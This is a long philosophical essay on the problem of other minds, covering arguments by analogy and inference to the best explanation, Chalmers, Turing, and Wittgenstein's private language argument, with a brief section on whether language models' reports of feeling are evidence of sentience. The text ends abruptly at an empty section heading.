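The argument by analogy generalises from one person's experience to billions of others. In *Analogies and Other Minds* (2009), Benham quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who thinks that such an inference hardly deserves to be called an argument. Dupré compares it to coming across a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make a noise.

Ayer replied that I have thousands of cases, because I have often been in pain and groaned. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, objects that all of these cases come from me, like balls drawn from a single urn. However many balls I draw from one urn, I learn nothing about the next unless I have some reason to think that the two have similar contents. Hyslop adds that Ayer's cases support the wrong conclusion. I want to know whether each person I meet has a mind, but the cases suggest only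 that a good deal of human behaviour comes with mental states, which would be true even if only half of all human bodies ever had minds.

Richard Sikora tried to get around this in 1977 by dividing the inference into two steps. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he first argued only that certain kinds of experience go with other bodies, without saying whose experiences they are. He thought that my many correlations between experience and behaviour were enough for this step. In the second step, if the apparent memories that go with your body are the kind that a single mind would have, I have a reason to think that they belong to one. Benham objects that the correlations in the first step still come from one individual.

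Benham replies that the objection confuses the size of a sample with how representative it is. A chemist who tests one lump of gold can draw conclusions about all gold, because lumps of gold hardly differ in the relevant ways. But a sample of a thousand can mislead if it comes from an unusual group. On this view, the strength of an analogy depends much more on how many relevant similarities and differences there are between me and other people than on how many people I start from.

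The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "relevant". Robert Pargetter, who prefers to argue that other minds are the best explanation of behaviour, objected that it is hard to show, without assuming what I want to prove, that the differences between me and others do not matter. One difference always remains, because I am drawing a conclusion about someone else from evidence about myself.

Sober argues more generally that, without background knowledge, an observation neither supports nor undermines a generalisation. My having a navel is a good reason to think that you have one, but my owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that you own one. The two inferences have the same form, but we judge them differently because we know that navels come from the way all human beings develop in the womb, whereas bow ties depend on taste. Sober concludes that the fact that I have a certain mental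 state when I behave in a certain way is, by itself, no reason to think that you do.

### Like causes, like effects

Hyslop and Jackson thought that my own case could supply the background knowledge. We usually need many cases to show that one thing causes another, because a single case may be a coincidence. But they argued that if one case is enough to establish the causal link, we do not need more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they used the spectrum of helium as an example of respectable reasoning by analogy. On Earth, helium gives out light in a characteristic pattern of colours. When the same pattern appears in sunlight, we can conclude that there is helium on the sun without a sample.

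Astronomers saw helium's yellow line in sunlight decades before chemists isolated the gas on Earth, so sodium, which chemists already knew, would have been a better example. We can infer either element from its spectrum because we know that no other element produces that pattern. But to infer your pain from your groan in the same way, I would have to know that nothing else produces groans like yours, and the sceptic suggests that something else might.

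Hyslop later objected that the usual form of the argument depends on a false principle, that like effects have like causes. Either a match or lightning, for example, can start a fire. He argued that the sound principle is that like causes have like effects, so the argument should begin with the causes of my mental states, not the behaviour they produce. I have reason to think that states of my brain cause my pain. Your brain is like mine and enters a similar state when you burn your hand, so you feel pain too. By this standard, the half of Russell's postulate that allows me to infer an unobserved cause from an observed effect is unsound.

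The change also affects which sceptical possibilities the argument can answer. A zombie's brain would duplicate mine but produce no experience, so like causes would have unlike effects. If the laws of nature apply equally to everyone, there are no zombies, even if I can imagine them without contradiction. The holograms in the lonely being scenario have no brains, so the principle does not apply to them. Before using the argument, I would have to show that the people around me are not holograms.

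I can learn something about the causes of my pain by experimenting on myself. Burns hurt me in summer and winter, standing and sitting, which rules out season and posture, and a toothache stops when a dentist numbs the nerve, which shows that the nerve matters. But I can only test factors that vary in my life. If pain also required something that I have always had and nobody else has, no experiment on myself would reveal it. I have to assume that there is no such thing, and this is where the argument relies on the uniformity of nature.

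Another disadvantage of Hyslop's version is that people believed in other minds long before they knew what brains do, and most people have never seen a brain. They knew that others are born, eat, bleed and die as they do, which is some reason to expect that others are also similar inside. But if the argument is good only with the support of neuroscience, it does not explain how a child or a medieval farmer knew that other people feel pain.

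### How much one case is worth

The following calculation, constructed for this report, shows how the strength of the argument depends on how alike I assume brains to be. Let u be my credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that human brains are alike in whether they produce experience. If they are alike, either all of them produce it or none do, and before considering my own case I treat these as equally likely. I give my remaining credence, 1 − u, to the hypothesis that brains vary, in which case each brain has an independent chance of one half of producing experience.

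Now I take into account that I am conscious. If brains are alike, the next person I meet is certainly conscious as well. If brains vary, the next person's chance is still one half. My credence that the next person is conscious is therefore:

u × 1 + (1 − u) × ½ = (1 + u)/2

Suppose I assign probability u to people being alike in whether they have minds. Before I consider my own case, the probability that another person has a mind is 0.5, whatever the value of u. My own case adds u/2, which raises the probability to 0.95 if u is 0.9, but only to 0.6 if u is 0.2. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much uniformity I assumed at the start.

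My own case does not support that uniformity. The chance that I would be conscious was one half whether brains are alike or vary, so finding that I am conscious leaves u unchanged. Observing that a second person was also conscious would favour uniformity, because the chance that two given people are both conscious is one half if brains are alike but only a quarter if they vary. If I could observe that ten people were conscious, including me, u would rise from 0.2 to more than 0.99. But I can't observe anyone else's consciousness, so I can never get this evidence.

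The same model makes it very unlikely that I am the only mind. Even with u at 0.2 and only ten other people in the world, the chance that none of them is conscious is 0.8 × (½)¹⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. An epistemological solipsist could accept this figure and still deny that I *know* other minds exist, as in the lottery example. A more stubborn sceptic would add a hypothesis that the model leaves out, on which my brain is the only one that produces experience. My own case fits that hypothesis, so it cannot count against it. I can call the hypothesis arbitrary because it makes one brain an exception for no reason, but that judgement does not come from the evidence.

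### A sample that chose itself

My own case is not a random draw from the human population. Only a conscious being can wonder whether it is conscious and find that it is. A zombie might say the same words, but it would not find anything. Anyone who goes through the argument therefore has to start from a favourable case. Similarly, a pollster who telephones people to ask whether they own a telephone learns almost nothing about how common telephones are, because everyone who answers will say yes.

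The calculation treated my being conscious as something that could have turned out otherwise. Suppose instead that, because of the selection, I learn only that at least one human brain produces experience. With billions of brains, that was practically certain if brains vary, but had only an even chance if they are all alike. My credence in uniformity therefore falls from u to u/(2 − u). My credence that the next person is conscious becomes about 0.91 instead of 0.95 if u was 0.9, and about 0.56 instead of 0.6 if u was 0.2. How to treat evidence that only certain observers could have is controversial, but the choice makes little difference in this example.

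The selection matters even less if I am looking for causes, as Hyslop proposes. Although a telephone survey can only reach people with telephones, a pollster who takes one respondent's telephone apart can learn what makes it ring, and can expect any telephone with the same parts to ring too. Similarly, if I discover what in my brain causes pain, it does not matter how I came to study my own case.

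The argument by analogy would lead to a false conclusion if consciousness depended on a rare feature of the brain, found in one person in a million. Everyone able to ask whether other people are conscious would have that feature, and would be inclined to think that ordinary brains are enough. I could discover the mistake only by comparing my brain closely with other people's, and even then I would have to guess which differences mattered.

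### Learning what pain is from my own case

The objections so far are about whether other people have pain, given that I know what it is. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm objected to a prior assumption, that I learn what thoughts and feelings are from my own case. Matthews (1998) quotes a paper that Malcolm gave four decades earlier, in which he calls this "the most fundamental error of the argument from analogy". Malcolm found the same error in a version by H. H. Price, who compared my language with the sounds and signs that others produce, instead of comparing my body with theirs.

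According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if I learn what "pain" means only from my own pain, I will take it to mean "my pain", and the idea that you are in pain will make no sense to me. Saying that you have the same thing I have does not seem to help. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose argument against a private language influenced Malcolm, compared this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock.

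If the objection is right, the argument by analogy leads to conceptual solipsism. But the argument may not need the assumption that Malcolm attacks. Mill's first premise is that burns cause me pain, and I can know this however I learned the word "pain". Even if I learned it as a child from adults who said "that must hurt" when I fell over, I do not have to watch myself to find out that a burn hurts. Malcolm could answer that anyone who learned the word this way already knows how to tell when other people are in pain. That would make the argument unnecessary, but it would not show that any of its premises is false.

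Wittgenstein's comparison with "five o'clock on the sun" is also less damaging to the argument by analogy than it looks. We tell the time by the sun's position in the sky, and there is no such position on the sun itself, so we can say exactly why "five o'clock" has no use there. Someone who thinks "pain" has no use beyond their own case needs to give a similar explanation.

One argument in the encyclopedia is that if there is no logical connection between mind and body, I should find it as easy to conceive of a table in pain as of a person in pain, yet the idea of a table in pain makes no sense. A defender of the analogy can reply that the connection is causal. Even if I could conceive of a table in pain, I would have no reason to think any table was in pain, since tables have nothing like the nerves and brain that cause pain in me.

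### Bodies less like mine

Animals are an intermediate case between tables and people, and Sober shows how evolutionary biology could provide the background assumptions for extending the argument to them. Suppose that human beings and chimpanzees behave in the same way in some situation, and that a certain mental state produces the behaviour in human beings. If chimpanzees share that mental state, a single evolutionary change in a common ancestor could account for the behaviour in both species. If some other mechanism produces the behaviour in chimpanzees, there must have been at least two changes. Biologists often prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes, and the primatologist Frans de Waal has used this reasoning to defend ascribing human mental states to closely related species.

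The inference covers only mental states that explain behaviour we share. If chimpanzees pursue food as we do, that may be a reason to think they have desires, but it is no reason to think they have beliefs about what other chimpanzees believe. Sober says that to show they have such beliefs, we would need to find behaviour that animals with simpler thoughts would not produce, and even then we would have to consider other explanations for it.

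The case for a shared mental state also weakens if the behaviour evolved separately. Some ants capture other ants and put them to work, but this doesn't justify inferring that they have the motives of human slave owners. The case is weaker too if the behaviour is produced by one brain state in us and a different one in another species. Evolution then had to make at least two changes whether or not the two species share a mental state, so supposing that they do is no simpler than supposing they don't.

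An octopus shelters an injured arm much as I would shelter a burnt hand. Our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had a far simpler nervous system than either of us. Large brains evolved separately in the two lineages and have very different structures. To infer from the octopus's behaviour that it feels pain, I would need to reason from like effects to like causes, an inference that Hyslop rejects. Reasoning from like causes to like effects is sounder, but it does not help much here because I do not know whether the causes are alike in the ways that matter.

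The earlier formula can describe this if u is now my credence that an animal's nervous system is like mine in whether it produces experience. If, for illustration, I put u at 0.8 for a chimpanzee and 0.1 for an octopus, the results are 0.9 and 0.55. As bodies become less like mine, the result falls towards the one half I started with, but never below it. A very different body takes away the argument's evidence without being evidence that the octopus feels nothing.

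## Other minds as the best explanation of behaviour

When a person groans or an octopus shelters an injured arm, the behaviour needs an explanation, however little the octopus's body resembles mine. Many philosophers who gave up the argument by analogy turned to inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. In 1964, for example, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found a faint noise in their radio antenna that they could not explain. Cosmologists concluded that it was heat left over from the Big Bang, because the rival theory, on which the universe has always looked much the same, could not explain it nearly as well. They could conclude this without comparing our universe with others whose beginnings someone had observed. Perhaps I can likewise infer that you are in pain without first comparing you with me.

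### Pain and electrons

Robert Pargetter set out the argument in 1984. *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (Stemmer 1987), a reply to Pargetter, repeats his example. A man has a deep, bleeding cut in one hand. He clutches it with the other, looks pale and tense, groans, and says "My hand is hurting". Pargetter argues that the best explanation is that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like mine in similar circumstances.

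A hypothesis about a few of someone's beliefs and desires can explain many actions that would otherwise seem unrelated. If the man wants his pain to stop and believes that tablets will stop it, I can expect him to look for tablets, to ask me for some if the cupboard is empty, and to refuse them if he learns that they are made of sugar. The hypothesis also has to be detailed. Stemmer points out that if the man later cuts his leg, and later still enjoys a cookie, I have to suppose that he is in a different mental state each time, because he behaves differently each time.

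According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if your mental states best explain your behaviour, I have the same kind of reason to believe in them as physicists have to believe in electrons, which nobody sees but which explain what we do see. All the evidence comes from your behaviour, so I am not generalising from my own case, and you do not have to resemble me. The argument can therefore extend to other species, and to people who behave or feel very differently from most. Nobody can check its conclusion directly, but the same is true of many arguments in physics.

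### Puppets, exceptions and strange minds

Pargetter considered three rival hypotheses and found them all implausible. One is that God moves other people like puppets. God would be another mind, as Descartes' demon would, but I would still be wrong to believe that the people I have met have minds. A solipsist could replace God with a mindless mechanism that produces the same behaviour.

Another rival hypothesis is that mental states cause my behaviour but something else causes everyone else's. This is the closest of the three to solipsism. It requires two explanations for the same kind of behaviour, and it doesn't explain why I should be the exception.

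The remaining rival hypothesis is that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine. When you burn your hand, you might have a sensation that I have never had and could not imagine. This would undermine much of what I believe about your feelings, but you would still have a mind, so the hypothesis does not support solipsism.

### Rivals that predict the same behaviour

Probability theory shows how far behaviour can count against the puppets. Let M be the hypothesis that other people have minds, P the hypothesis that God moves them, and E the evidence of how they behave. Then:

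Pr(M | E) / Pr(P | E) = [Pr(M) / Pr(P)] × [Pr(E | M) / Pr(E | P)]

How much more probable M is than P once I have the evidence depends on how much more probable it was beforehand and how much better it predicts the evidence. Statisticians call Pr(E | M) the likelihood of M. It is the probability of the evidence if M is true, which is different from the probability of M given the evidence.

Suppose that M and P start out equally probable and that M makes E certain. If P is only the claim that God moves people somehow, he might have made them walk in circles or hum all day. If he had a hundred equally likely options, only one of which looks like ordinary human life, then Pr(E | P) is 0.01, and E makes M a hundred times as probable as P.

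A defender of the puppet hypothesis can answer that God moves people exactly as they would move if they had minds. This tailored hypothesis makes E certain, so it has the same likelihood as M, and no further behaviour could favour one over the other. But it is only one of the hundred ways in which P could be true, so its prior probability (its probability before the evidence comes in) is a hundredth of P's. M is still a hundred times more probable than the tailored hypothesis, because tailoring it to the evidence moved its disadvantage from the likelihood to the prior probability.

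The figure of a hundred is a guess about what God would want. A God who wished to deceive me, or to keep me company, would choose the lifelike option every time, and the puppets would then not have this disadvantage. Pargetter needs another reason to find them less plausible than people with minds, and the obvious one is simplicity. To move a man as if he had a mind, God must work out what a man with those beliefs and desires would do. The puppet hypothesis therefore includes all the psychology of the ordinary hypothesis, plus a God who uses it to move the puppets.

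### Why simplicity might be a guide to truth

A sceptic will ask why the simpler hypothesis should be more likely to be true. Sober answers this question for the special case of evolution. He prefers a hypothesis that requires fewer evolutionary changes only because, under certain assumptions, it makes the evidence more probable.

He assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no change is certain or impossible, and that two lineages evolve independently once they split. Suppose that either pain or some other inner mechanism could make a creature groan. These assumptions then imply that I am more likely to groan from pain if you do than if the other mechanism makes you groan.

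Suppose our common ancestor was equally likely to have had either mechanism, and each of us has a 90 per cent chance of having the ancestor's. If you have pain, the probability that I have it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If you have the other mechanism, it is 0.18. By the same arithmetic, finding that I have pain raises the probability that you have it from 0.5 to 0.82. If each of us had only a 60 per cent chance of matching the ancestor, as distant relatives might, the probability would rise only to 0.52.

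Ancestry thus gives me a reason to expect people to be alike, which my own case could not. Other common causes can also provide one. If influenza is spreading through my town, my having it is some evidence that my neighbour has it, although we are not related. Sober concludes that the problem of other minds is a search for common causes that would make your mental states resemble mine.

Sober's argument does not give actual probabilities, and it seems to need information that a solipsist lacks. To find out whether pain runs in families, I would have to know which other people have it. Sober replies that he is asking only whether my own case adds to the evidence I already have, which does not require starting from total ignorance about everyone else. This is a fair reply for a biologist who studies chimpanzees, but a solipsist does start from ignorance, and may also doubt that the figures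 they meet have ancestors.

### How improbable are the holograms?

Helton questions whether the lonely being scenario is improbable enough to dismiss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that future computers will be powerful enough to simulate whole civilisations, and that advanced beings would want to run many such simulations, for research or entertainment. If so, we are probably living in one. Bostrom assumed the simulated people would be conscious, but Helton asks why they should be. Machines that respected human rights would hesitate to create billions of people who would suffer from disease and natural disasters. They might create a few, just as scientists who experiment on animals think their research justifies some suffering. The most probable simulation might then have only one conscious inhabitant.

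Similar machines might surround the last living human with holograms to study how people behave in company. Helton argues that anyone who takes Bostrom's argument seriously cannot reject this scenario just because it sounds like science fiction, but does not claim that it has happened.

One difficulty is that most of what I know about computers comes from other people. If those people are holograms, I have little reason to trust what they told me, which was what made the scenario plausible. Another difficulty is that an ordinary history contains billions of conscious people, while each lonely being scenario contains one. Unless such scenarios outnumber ordinary histories by billions to one, most conscious people live among others. This reply treats me as a typical conscious person, which some philosophers would dispute, but it shows that the sceptic has to assume more than that such scenarios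 are possible, or even common.

### An explanation that leaves experience out

The zombie hypothesis is harder to answer, because nobody has to tailor it to fit the evidence. Pargetter agreed that a good explanation must take account of all the available evidence, and Stemmer replies that this includes neurology. For example, cutting certain nerve pathways often reduces the groaning of someone with an injured hand. Anyone who explains the groaning by a mental state must therefore also posit a neurological state. But if the neurological state is enough to produce the groan, we can drop the mental state and have a simpler hypothesis that still predicts everything we observe.

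The comparison with electrons counts against Pargetter. Physicists accept electrons because theories that include them predict more than their rivals, or are at least no more complicated. Stemmer argues that adding mental states makes a theory more complicated without helping it predict anything new. Asking the man how he feels does not help, because his brain also causes him to say "I am in pain".

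The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, imagines a zombie twin who writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness. Some physical explanation must account for what the twin writes, since only physical processes occur in his world. The same processes occur in Chalmers, so the same explanation accounts for what he writes too, and it does not mention experience. We can set out the resulting objection to Pargetter as follows:

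1. Physical causes are enough to explain everything that other people do, including what they say about their feelings.
2. An explanation in terms of those causes does not imply that anyone has experiences.
3. Inference to the best explanation supports only what the explanation needs or implies.
4. So it does not support the conclusion that other people have experiences.

The objection does not apply to a good deal of the mind. Chalmers compares memory with temperature. Explaining a gas's behaviour by the motion of its molecules does not make its temperature irrelevant, because a description of the molecules already implies the temperature. In the same way, a full description of how someone's brain stores and uses information implies that the person remembers things. If memory, belief and desire are functional states, defined by their causes and effects, the best explanation of your behaviour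 includes them. Pargetter's argument then gives me a reason to think that you are not one of the faux-folk, but no reason to think that you are not a zombie.

Experience is not needed to explain my own groans either, and Chalmers finds it especially troubling that experience is not needed to explain why I say that I am conscious. When people correctly believe that there is water somewhere, the water is usually part of the reason they believe it. But I can know about my own pain even if it explains none of my groans, because I do not infer it from them. I have no such direct knowledge of your pain. If experience had no effects at all, the difficulty would be worse because, as Gomes notes, there may then be no way for anyone to know about another person's experience. Chalmers claims only that we can explain behaviour without experience, and leaves open whether experience causes anything.

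### If pain is a state of the brain

Identity theorists, who hold that pain is a certain state of the brain, will say that Stemmer has treated one thing as two. If pain is the neurological state that makes the man groan, we cannot deny the pain and still accept the state. Stemmer comes close to agreeing, since he allows us to keep saying that the man has a pain in his hand, provided that we mean a neurological state, and he says the same about his own pain. An identity theorist can reply that Stemmer's hypothesis is then a theory of what other minds are, rather than an alternative to believing in them.

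Functionalists have a similar answer. On their view, if the best explanation of the man's behaviour is that he is in a state that is caused by injury and makes him groan and want it to stop, then he is in pain.

Chalmers objects that even if pain is a brain state, an explanation in terms of the brain does not show that it is. He argues that I can know everything about a brain and still conceive of it without experience, but I cannot know everything about a gas and still conceive of it without its temperature. Many identity theorists reply that what we can conceive is a poor guide to what is possible.

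Even if identity theorists are right that pain is a brain state, I still have to find out which one. Watching other people won't tell me, because I would see only their brains and behaviour. I have to start with the brain states that accompany pain in me, and then assume that the same states are pain in you. So identity theorists still rely on my own case, even though they don't count pain as something extra. Functionalists can avoid this by defining pain in terms of what it does, but then they have to convince others that the definition leaves nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hyslop's view that no theory of mind has an advantage over the others in supporting belief in other minds.

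One can also deny that physical causes are enough to explain behaviour. Descartes believed that the mind acts on the body, and Wigner believed that consciousness affects physical systems. Chalmers mentions Avshalom Elitzur's 1989 argument that, since people talk about consciousness, the laws of physics must be incomplete. If experience affects what people do, it can be part of the best explanation of their behaviour. But we would need evidence that physical causes are not enough, and people's talk about consciousness is not such evidence if brain processes can explain it.

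### Laws without exceptions

Chalmers accepts that we can explain behaviour without experience, but still thinks an inference to the best explanation supports other minds. He wants to explain the close match, in his own case, between experience and awareness, rather than behaviour itself. By "awareness" he means roughly that information is available to guide what a person does and says. When I see a red cup beside a blue one, I have two different colour experiences, and I can also tell the cups apart, reach for the one I want and report its colour. The match is too regular and detailed to be a coincidence, so there is probably a law behind it.

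The simplest law is that awareness always comes with experience. But other laws would fit my evidence just as well. Awareness might produce experience only when combined with an extra ingredient, which Chalmers calls an X-factor, such as being Australian, being within a hundred million miles of a star, or being one particular person. He rejects these laws because the additions are arbitrary and explain nothing, like adding "unless the objects involved are made of gold" to Newton's law of action and reaction. If the simplest law is true, anyone who is aware in this sense also has experiences.

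This answers the objection about idle experience by changing what the inference explains. Your behaviour is evidence that you have the right functional states, and the law connects those states with experience. Like Hyslop's version of the argument by analogy, the inference relies on like causes having like effects. Chalmers adds that we should expect this because a law with exceptions is more complicated than one without. He admits to assuming that "the world is a simple and reasonable place", but says that physicists assume the same.

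The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. Physicists have tested Newton's law on many materials, including gold, but nobody has tested the law about awareness on a second person's experience. The only reason to prefer the simple law is therefore its prior plausibility. Still, a sceptic who won't favour laws that lack arbitrary exceptions will have trouble predicting anything, because a law such as "All unsupported stones fall, except those dropped next Tuesday" also fits every observation to date.

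Chalmers treats a requirement for living cells as another X-factor. This is less obvious, since I am the only being I can be sure is conscious, and I am made of cells. He supports his view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in his brain, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job. His behaviour never changes. If silicon could not support experience, his experience would either vanish suddenly with one more chip or fade gradually. If it faded, then halfway through he might praise the bright red of a basketball player's shirt while experiencing only a tepid pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. The dispute has no bearing on whether my neighbours are conscious, because they are made of cells too.

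### What my own case adds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Melnyk argued against Pargetter in 1994 that the behaviour ordinary people can observe is not enough to justify belief in other minds unless they also draw on their own experience. The difficulty is clearest with what the encyclopedia calls the "hurtfulness" of pain. From your behaviour I can infer a state that injury causes and that makes you groan, but I cannot tell from that description that the state hurts. I know what hurting is only because I have been hurt. Physicists need no such first-hand experience to understand their claims about electrons.

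Melnyk suggested that a complete answer to the problem of other minds would have to combine approaches. Your behaviour, together with what we know about human bodies and ancestry, makes it very probable that you have functional states like mine. I know from my own case that such states come with experience in at least one person. The preference for laws without exceptions then lets me infer that your states come with experience too.

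The combined argument is stronger than either part alone, because the argument by analogy gave no good reason to treat me as representative and the inference from behaviour did not establish anything about experience. But adding steps does not make the conclusion more certain. If I am 99 per cent sure that you have the right functional states, and 90 per cent sure that such states always come with experience, this argument should make me only about 89 per cent sure that you are conscious. The conclusion can be no more certain than the least secure step, from functional states to experience. The argument still gives me a good reason to believe that you are conscious, and an epistemological solipsist can accept that.

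Everett (2000), in *Other voices, other minds*, argues that other people's testimony can independently support that step. Suppose I hear sounds from a figure called Denny Stampe, without assuming that he has a mind. Whenever he produces the sounds "there is a chicken in the truck", I look and find a chicken. After thousands of successes with other sentences, I have reason to think what he says is usually true. If he then says "I am in pain", I have reason to believe that too. I can reason this way about the dark side of the moon without observing it, so perhaps I can do the same about his mind.

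The argument avoids generalising from a single person's experience, but it generalises from one kind of statement to another. I have checked what Stampe says about chickens but never what he says about his experiences. A zombie would be just as reliable about chickens and would also say it was in pain. So testimony is mainly useful for finding out what somebody feels once I already have another reason to believe that they feel something.

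### Turing and the machines that imitate us

In the paper that introduced his test for thinking machines, the British mathematician Turing (1950) considered an objection from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, which is the solipsist's position. Turing noted that instead of arguing about this forever, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

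Turing allowed that solipsism might be the most logical view to hold, but he thought that most people would give up Jefferson's objection rather than become solipsists. In his test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human being and tries to tell which is which. He imagined a machine that could defend a sonnet it had written, explaining under questioning that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If the machine could keep giving answers this good, he expected Jefferson to accept the test.

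This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It is weaker against someone who believes in other minds because they are the best explanation of behaviour, since the same words can have different explanations. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make this point about LaMDA, a Google language model, in an essay excerpted by YFile (2023). The model's training data contain much information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, and its designers built it to produce the kind of text a human would write. We should therefore expect it to describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any, and it could do so without intending to deceive anyone.

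In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch calls this the gaming problem. A system may show signs of feeling because it feels, or because it has learned what persuades us. If its words are about equally probable either way, they give almost no support to either hypothesis. Sober reached a similar conclusion about computers with a different argument. Computers share no ancestors with us, and we build them to produce certain behaviour, so my own case gives me little reason to think that their behaviour comes from a mechanism like mine.

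*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends a view closer to Turing's. If a machine matched a human on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to use that evidence to attribute consciousness to the human but not the machine. The paper allows that consciousness may not be the best explanation of the machine's performance, and does not conclude that the machine is conscious in the way a person is. But Pargetter's requirement to use all the available evidence applies here too, and that evidence includes how a system came to behave as it does. Two witnesses may give the same account of an accident, but I will trust one less if I learn that he memorised the other's statement.

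Children, like language models, learn to talk about pain from other people, but imitation cannot fully explain how humans express pain. Babies cry when they are hurt before they can copy anyone's description of pain, and somebody had to describe feelings before others could imitate the descriptions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) states that training on human conversation gives a language model's behaviour a competing explanation that animal behaviour lacks. I can therefore distrust a language model's reports of feelings without becoming a solipsist about people.

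The gaming problem makes language models' words poor evidence for or against their having experiences. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put about fifty questions about consciousness to models with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and found that the models consistently denied being sentient. By Everett's reasoning, if a model is usually right about other things, I have some reason to believe its denial. But training can teach a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them. Kaiser and Enderby also examined the models' internal activity to check whether their answers matched what they represented as true. However, a system without experiences could pass this check, and one with experiences could be mistaken about them.

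*From cacophony to hierarchy* recommends looking past behaviour to how a system processes information. Doing so could show whether a machine has functional states like mine or produces the same words in some other way. If it has such states, Chalmers's simple law implies that it is conscious, but someone who thinks experience requires living cells will say it may not be.

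## Replies that reject the need for an inference

Mill and Pargetter disagreed about how to infer pain from a groan, but they agreed that an inference is needed. In their view, I observe a body that moves and makes sounds, and I have to work out whether it has a mind. The movements and sounds are neutral evidence, because they could be exactly the same without a mind.

Some twentieth-century philosophers rejected this picture. Wittgenstein, in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained of a "misleading parallel" between psychology and physics, as if psychologists studied processes in a separate, hidden realm. If behaviour is not neutral, I may not need an inference to know about other minds, and the weaknesses of the arguments from analogy and best explanation would no longer matter.

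### A diary of one sensation

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate sensations, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in code does not count, because somebody could break the code. Few philosophers have openly defended such a language, though Russell said in 1918 that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to each speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that many others have relied on the idea without noticing. When Descartes doubts everything outside his mind and still reports that he seems to feel warm, he assumes that he can identify this experience without help from his body or other people.

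Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a sensation that recurs. He writes "S" in a calendar on each day that he has it. He cannot explain "S" to anyone, so he has to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. The argument that this fails goes roughly as follows:

1. I concentrate on a sensation and write "S", intending the sign to stand for sensations of that kind.
2. This gives "S" a meaning only if it sets up a way of using the sign that I can later follow or fail to follow.
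3. When I write "S" again, I mean either the sensation I am having now or the kind I named before.
4. If I mean the one I am having now, anything I call "S" counts as S. I cannot be wrong, so I am not reporting anything.
5. If I mean the kind I named before, there must already have been a definite link between the sign and that kind of sensation. Remembering a link cannot create one, and nothing else in the story supplies it.
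6. So "S" has no meaning, even for me.

Wittgenstein says that checking the link against my own memory of it is like buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its report is true.

Many critics read step 5 as a doubt about memory. If I might misremember what "S" means, they replied, I might also misremember what "table" means, so the argument would rule out ordinary language too. The encyclopedia rejects this reading. If I forget which of my neighbours is called Ruth, there is still a fact for me to get wrong, whereas there may never have been a fact about what the private diarist's "S" means.

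Attending to something is not enough to name it. If I point at two nuts and say "two", a learner might think that "two" is the name of those nuts, or of their colour. Similarly, if I attend to a dull ache in my knee and write "S", I may not have named anything, because I have not settled whether a sharp ache in my knee, or a dull one in my elbow, would also be S. In ordinary life I already know that I am naming a sensation, and which differences matter, because I learned to talk about sensations from other people.

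A defender of private language can reply that some sensations seem alike to me, and that I will go on using "S" for those. Public naming also depends on people finding the same things alike, so it is not obvious why my own reactions should not count. Philosophers still disagree about what the argument is and whether it can meet this kind of reply. In *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, Law (2025) distinguishes three interpretations and rejects them all. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, also finds the diary argument unconvincing.

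Wittgenstein then supposes that whenever I write "S" in the diary, an instrument shows that my blood pressure has risen. This gives "S" a use and a meaning, but other people can learn that meaning, for example "the feeling I get when my blood pressure rises". Whether the sensation is the same each time in some further, private sense makes no difference to how I use the sign.

### Crusoe and the holograms

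Even if the argument succeeds, it does not prove that anyone else exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth and invents a language for his own use. The argument does not rule him out, because his island exists whatever he thinks about it, so he could try to mark the trees that bear sweet fruit and find that he had marked the wrong one. His language must be one that other people could learn, even if nobody ever has.

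The argument therefore works better against some sceptical scenarios than others. It threatens World B, where my own mind produces all my experiences. Nothing there is independent of my impressions, so my words might have no meaning. But the lonely being lives in a real physical world, among mindless holograms, and could have a language for the same reason that Crusoe could.

A stronger version would also rule out the holograms. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that I mean addition by "plus". Every sum I have done so far, such as 7 + 14 = 21, also fits some other rule that gives different answers for numbers I have never added. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about me settles which rule I mean, and that I mean addition if a community judges that I have passed its test for using the word. Holograms do not make such judgments,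 so on this view nobody surrounded only by holograms could mean anything by "plus".

The encyclopedia argues that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who attributed the puzzle to a misunderstanding. Careful commentators disagree about whether Wittgenstein thought that language needs an actual community; Malcolm thought he did. Anyone who thinks language needs one also has to say whether the community must still exist. The last survivor of a nuclear war would presumably still mean addition by "plus", so I may be able to conclude only that other people once existed.

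### Malcolm and the word "pain"

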